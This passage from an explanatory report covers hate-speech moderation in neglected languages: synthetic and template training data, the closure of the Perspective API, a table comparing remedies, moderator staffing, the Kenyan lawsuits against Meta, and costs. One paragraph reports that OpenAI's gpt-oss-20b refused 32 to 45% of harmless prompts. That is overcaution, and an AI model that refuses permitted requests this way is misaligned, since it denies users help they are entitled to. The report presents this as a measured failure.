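where *s* is the severity of a step (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and *P*(*s*) is the share of the ten judgements that chose it. If four judgements are 0.5, four are 0.75 and two are 1, the score is 0.7. Anything above 0.66 counts as harmful. Judging every item ten times is far too slow for live moderation, but the researchers needed to do it only once for each training example.

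The filtered dataset had 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked about 3,200 of them and found that 80% were good, 12% were awkwardly written but correctly labelled, and 8% were poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English. Since only four of the 32 checkers were Burmese, roughly a third or more of the Burmese examples checked must have been poor. The method therefore worked worst in Burmese, which is also one of the hardest languages for existing guard models.

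On everyday prompts about local culture, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 99 out of 100 in the Southeast Asian languages, but the best existing model scored 98. On the harder prompts about local taboos, it scored 62, compared with 48 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 59 for a Google model more than twice SEA-Guard's size. Synthetic data helped, but most of the difficulty remains. The SEA-Guard team had also built the benchmark. They left out Khmer and Lao because nobody had made a safety test for either language.

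Templates are a cheaper way to generate data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes sentences with blanks that are filled with the names of real local groups, institutions and events. This avoids the American references that remain in translated data. The method is meant for training chatbots, but it could also produce examples for classifiers. Each harmful prompt is paired with a closely matched harmless one, which helps identify models that avoid harmful answers by refusing too much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never complied with the harmful prompts but refused 32 to 45% of the harmless ones.

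### What the Perspective API's closure removes

Perspective, the best-known free tool, will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Perspective launched in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including comments on the *New York Times* website. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Its 18 languages include Hindi, Indonesian and Arabic but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Its closure may therefore leave a small Hindi news site without its only free filter, but it does not directly affect a forum in Hausa.

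Jigsaw's toxicity filter, Perspective, was never very good in Hindi. A 2021 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by about half.

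The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its F1 score on RabakBench's Tamil items was only 7. Some forums have already moved to language models. According to the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, customers of the forum software Discourse use a language model that each community can give its own instructions.

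Researchers also lose the ability to repeat old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so developers can at least compare new classifiers with the old one on those texts. Hartmann's group has also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave annotators.

### Choosing a remedy

The results in this table come from different tests and measures, so they can't rank the remedies.

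| Remedy | Languages covered | Data needed | Best result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | 17 tested | No local labels, but good translation | Beat off-the-shelf classifiers in 9 of the 10 languages with meaningful scores | Worse than guessing in 6 languages |
| Train on a few languages (CREST) | 100 | 30,000 English examples, translated | F1 of 83 to 86 in 11 unseen languages | Barely better than flagging everything on one Thai test |
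| Build for one place (LionGuard 2) | 4, including partial Tamil | 26,207 texts, mostly local | F1 of 88 in Singlish | F1 of 67 in Tamil |
| Policy at run time (gpt-oss-safeguard 20B) | Any the model can read | A written policy | F1 of 85 in African languages with an English policy | F1 of 78 with a translated policy |
| Synthetic data (SEA-Guard) | 8 | 870,000 generated examples per language | 99 out of 100 on everyday local prompts | 62 on local taboos, and many poor Burmese examples |

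For a language with no labelled data, the best start is probably to translate the posts or to give a large model a written policy that lists local terms. Native speakers should first check the results on a few hundred real posts to see whether either method works. Until they have, it is safer to use the scores to decide which posts people review first than to remove posts automatically. Neither method will help much if the translations are poor and the model handles the language badly.

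A few thousand labels can support a small classifier if enough of the posts are hateful. At the prevalence in the Twitter audit, 5,000 random posts would contain only about 15 hateful ones. Annotators would have to look for posts that are likely to be hateful to build the training set, and keep a separate random sample for testing. Even 150 hateful tweets were too few for the Yoruba model, while GPT-4o did much better with 20 labelled examples in its prompt. It therefore makes sense to try some of the labels in a prompt first and pool the rest with data from related languages.

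An active research community can maintain a classifier for its own language. LionGuard 2 shows that the computing can cost almost nothing, so most of the money can go to people who collect posts, label them and notice new slang. These people could also remove bad synthetic examples like the Burmese ones. If the researchers build on an open embedding model that they can run themselves, their classifier will keep working even if the company behind the model stops supporting it.

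## Which remedies through staffing, community work and law have been tried?

Platforms have hired speakers of neglected languages after crises and given local groups special channels for urgent reports. Some laws now require companies to disclose their staffing or publish their rules in local languages. Few of these remedies have figures showing their results. The clearest gain was in Burmese, where Facebook found far more hate speech on its own after hiring about 100 reviewers. Speakers of smaller languages have built useful datasets, but platforms rarely say whether they use them.

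### Crisis teams and regional hubs

In November 2018 Facebook reported that it had hired 99 of the 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers it had promised that April. It also said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter and had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. Facebook was also improving its software, so the figures can't show how much the reviewers contributed. They leave out hate speech that nobody found. Most of the hiring came after the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya.

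Results from Ethiopia are less encouraging. Facebook still approved Global Witness's follow-up ads in Amharic after Meta said it had added local staff, though those ads mainly tested Facebook's software rather than its staff.

A policy lead at an American platform told Elswah and colleagues that the team considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure. When language did come up, teams relied on machine translation.

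Regional hubs are more permanent. According to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023), the outsourcing company Sama once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi. It employed people from Ethiopia and other African countries, who could read languages that few Kenyans know. One Ethiopian moderator, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each item. In January 2022 he recognised friends among the victims in a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia, and his supervisor refused him a five-minute break.

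Other hubs recruit less widely. Elswah and colleagues found that companies moderating Kiswahili often hire only people from the country where they operate, to avoid dealing with visas. Kenyans therefore review most Kiswahili content, although Tanzania has more Kiswahili speakers.

In the survey by Elswah and colleagues, about 22% of Kiswahili respondents said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 41% for Maghrebi Arabic, 42% for Quechua and 58% for Tamil. Kiswahili speakers also described better results when they reported other people's posts. Outsourcing companies moderate from Morocco, Tunisia and Peru as well as Nairobi, so the Nairobi hubs may not explain these differences. Readers also can't tell from the answers how many of the removals were mistakes.

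Hiring moderators who speak a language doesn't help much if the rules make no sense in that language. One large platform didn't hire speakers of Indigenous languages until a few years ago, and it then gave them rules translated from English into Spanish and from Spanish into Quechua. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so they broke no written rule and stayed up. The moderators knew the language best but had little power to change the rules.

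### Reporting channels for local groups

Nearly a year before war broke out in Tigray, the UN's expert on freedom of expression urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts. Meta has such a channel, its trusted partner programme. But Ethiopian partners complained that the company was complacent about their reports, according to the opinion piece *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). One partner recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

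*Safety at Stake*, a 2023 report by the media nonprofit Internews, has the most useful figures on response times. It draws on interviews with about two dozen partners that report content to Meta. Partners in Ukraine could expect a reply within 72 hours, while reports about the Tigray war could go unanswered for months. Both countries had the reporting channel, so the difference probably came from how many people Meta assigned to it and how urgently the company treated each war. A quick reply can still be wrong, and the interviews do not provide removal rates by language.

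Ordinary users have even less influence. About two-thirds of the people Elswah and colleagues surveyed had reported a post, and many never learned what the platform did about it. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports.

The DSA makes a similar channel mandatory within the EU. National regulators approve expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to these organisations' notices of illegal content. The law sets no deadline in hours, but a Latvian group, for example, can complain to a regulator if a platform ignores it, while an Ethiopian partner has no such regulator to turn to.

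### Datasets and word lists built by speakers

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, showed that a community could produce datasets without a large company. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) describes how people without formal training helped the network translate texts and evaluate software. The network produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and people checked the output in about a third of them. Many of the researchers whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed similarly enlisted students and friends to label posts. This keeps costs down, but the work then depends on people's free time, as the Quechua team in Peru found.

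Tattle, an Indian technology group, built a browser extension called Uli that hides slurs in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Eighteen activists and researchers with experience of gendered abuse labelled Twitter posts for the accompanying dataset. They judged separately whether a post was abusive when aimed at a woman or LGBTQ person and whether it was abusive when aimed at someone else (*The Uli Dataset*, Arora and colleagues, 2023). A single label would have lost this distinction, which matters for comments that sound like compliments.

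Uli works in the user's browser, so Tattle didn't need Twitter's permission to release it. But it protects only people who install it, and abusive posts stay online for everyone else.

Google funds the Amplify Initiative, which supplied the questions for *UbuntuGuard*. Local researchers recruited experts, who used an Android app to write and annotate 8,091 questions in seven languages, including Luganda, Swahili and Chichewa. Other researchers have evidently found the questions useful, but it is harder to tell whether they have changed how Google moderates content.

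The same is true of most community datasets. The researchers Elswah and colleagues interviewed felt that technology companies underused or ignored their work. No large platform appears to have said publicly that it uses AfriHate or the Uli dataset in moderation. A company could be using them without saying so, but then their creators can't check whether they helped.

Communities may also have reasons to restrict access. Lucas and colleagues point to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that kept control of recordings of its language. They suggest letting communities allow research but bar commercial use, and giving them a share of any benefits. A platform would then have to negotiate before using a dataset, which might slow adoption but would give speakers bargaining power.

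### Tip lines on messaging apps

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the company nor outside researchers can scan private chats for rumours. A tip line lets users forward a suspicious message to fact-checkers, who can reply in the same chat. During India's 2019 election, one tip line accepted messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Bengali and Malayalam.

In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (2022), Kazemi and colleagues compared submissions to a tip line with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tip line covered the most popular content well and often received it before it appeared in the public groups. This makes tip lines a good way to discover rumours. The study did not measure how many people stopped believing or forwarding them.

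Before the 2024 election, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a similar tip line for suspected AI-generated audio and video in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Fact-checkers can use such a line to investigate clips that platform software has missed. But they need to speak the language, and users need to know the line exists, so the smallest languages are again the hardest to serve.

### What laws require

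The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of the EU countries where they operate, consider linguistic differences when they assess risks, and report their moderators' language skills, but it sets no minimum number of moderators for any language. Baltic teams at Meta, TikTok and YouTube grew after reporting began, but X still listed no moderators for 12 official EU languages, and TikTok cut its EU workforce. Companies published few comparable figures before the law, so the increases can't be firmly credited to it.

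Germany's earlier law, the Network Enforcement Act, gave companies stronger incentives. It allowed large fines for failing to handle complaints about illegal posts properly, and required companies to offer complaint staff training in German at least twice a year. In 2019 a British parliamentary committee reported that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, and treated this as evidence that legislation can work. But some of those moderators reviewed posts in other languages, and while the law was still in force in 2022, the Twitter audit found no clear sign that the platform removed more hate in German than in other languages.

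India has imposed a narrower duty on platforms since 2022. They must make their rules available in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, as the user prefers. The list includes Bodo and Santali, in which reward models performed close to chance. The duty doesn't guarantee that moderators who read these languages will apply the rules.

### The Kenyan cases

Two sets of lawsuits in Kenya could have a greater effect, because they concern who is liable when moderation fails. The first is about Facebook posts in Ethiopia that, in October 2021, identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and accused him of links to rebels. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men shot him dead outside his home. His son sued Meta in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser who also faced false accusations on Facebook, and the Katiba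 Institute, a Kenyan legal group. Their demands include compensation for victims and more moderators in Nairobi.

Meta argued that the case belonged in the United States. The High Court disagreed, because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. It also found that the case raised new and complex legal questions and should go to a panel of several judges, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2025). Meta was due back in court on 12 November 2026 to oppose new evidence, Gathimba reports. Nearly four years after the filing, the court had still not decided whether Facebook bore any responsibility for the murder.

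The ruling on jurisdiction may give companies a reason to review Amharic posts from somewhere else, since a local review centre could expose them to local courts. Sama stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the filing, though Meta's contract was already ending for other reasons.

Moderators filed the other lawsuits. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions. In 2023, more than 180 others sued after losing their jobs, saying they had been punished for trying to organise a union. They also say that Majorel, which took over the work, refused to consider hiring them. If so, Facebook lost many of its most experienced moderators who spoke African languages at once.

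A Kenyan judge ruled in June 2023 that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, which supports the moderators. The ruling did not settle their claims, and mediation failed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the dismissal case against Meta to proceed, as MyJoyOnline reported. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions without giving a new date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026), and it appears not to have ruled since.

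The delay has become more costly for the moderators because Sama is now winding down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Losing work from Meta may also have contributed to the liquidation. In April, Meta ended another contract with Sama, which then announced more than 1,000 layoffs, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers in Kenya* (2026). By then Sama labelled data for AI systems and no longer moderated for Meta. If the moderators win but can recover money only from Sama, they may get very little, so it matters a great deal whether the court also holds Meta liable.

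### Appeals at the Oversight Board

Language also affects how the Oversight Board handles appeals. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025. English cases more often ended in a summary decision, a short ruling the Board issues after Meta admits its mistake, while cases in other languages more often went to a full panel. Outcomes did not differ significantly by language.

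This could be good or bad for speakers of other languages. A full panel can examine a rule in depth and recommend changes, as it did in the Urdu case about the Taliban, while a summary decision is usually simpler. One possible explanation is that Meta recognises its mistakes more readily in English. Another is that the Board chooses non-English cases because they raise harder questions. Chala's data can't separate these explanations.

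Similar outcomes also don't show that Meta treats languages equally. The Board chooses very few of the many appeals it receives, and the data leave out people who never appeal. The study also covers only 147 decisions across many languages, so it could miss a moderate difference in outcomes.

### Could better moderation help censors?

The main objection to all these remedies is that a government can use good moderation in a local language to silence its critics. A classifier that works well enough in Amharic to find threats can also be used to find complaints about the army. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 count by Freedom House, an American nonprofit, which found that at least 22 countries mandate automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech.

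Human moderators with local knowledge can enforce restrictive rules too. Elswah and colleagues found that TikTok removed videos from Gulf countries that showed women in short sleeves but allowed such videos from Tunisia. An Indian platform banned criticism of Periyar in Tamil but not in other Indian languages, because he is a social reformer revered in Tamil Nadu. So adapting rules to a language community can protect its majority from people who disagree.

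Lucas and colleagues reply that a few harms, such as child sexual abuse material, should be banned everywhere, while communities should help define local harms. They also want developers to measure how often a system refuses or blocks legitimate speech, which would help expose overreach if independent speakers of the language did the measuring. Community definitions are riskier because the people a platform consults may not include dissidents. Someone would still have to decide whether a community's ban on criticising Periyar was legitimate.

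Courts can limit what governments demand. In July 2026 Kenya's High Court struck down two provisions of a 2025 cybercrime law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning constitutionality of Sections 6 and 27*. One of them had allowed officials to order websites and apps to be blocked. This protection is much weaker in a country whose courts don't challenge the government.

The objection that moderation can aid government censorship applies more to automatic removal than to better appeals. A reviewer who reads Urdu and restores a wrongly removed news report protects speech, and a government gains little from that work. Where the risk of censorship is high, a platform could assign new staff to appeals first and publish, by language, the removals that governments request. But threats would stay up longer if nobody reviewed new posts.

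### What moderation costs per language

Companies don't publish what they spend on each language, and their contracts with outsourcing firms are secret. Wages give a rough lower bound on that spending. Wabe earned less than $2 an hour in Nairobi. The table uses that rate and the Twitter audit's hourly rates for Arabic ($4.53) and English ($20) to estimate the cost of keeping one reviewer on duty at all times. It also estimates the cost of the roughly 1,035 hours of labelling needed to find about 100 hateful posts in a random sample.

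| Hourly rate | One reviewer on duty all year | Labelling a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17,500 | $2,100 |
| $4.53 | $39,700 | $4,700 |
| $20 | $175,200 | $20,700 |

The first column of costs assumes 8,760 hours a year, enough to keep one moderator on duty around the clock, which would take a team of at least five. At 100 posts an hour, the team could read 2,400 a day, or 800 per eight-hour shift. The moderators interviewed by Elswah and colleagues reviewed 700 to 1,000 items a day, so that pace is realistic, though demanding.

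These sums are small for a company of Meta's size, but they leave out managers, training, translated rules and counselling. The low wages are also in dispute. In Barcelona, a contractor laid off 2,062 people who had moderated for Meta, and more than half of them had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). If courts in Spain or Kenya side with the workers, moderation will cost more in the languages where it is now cheapest.
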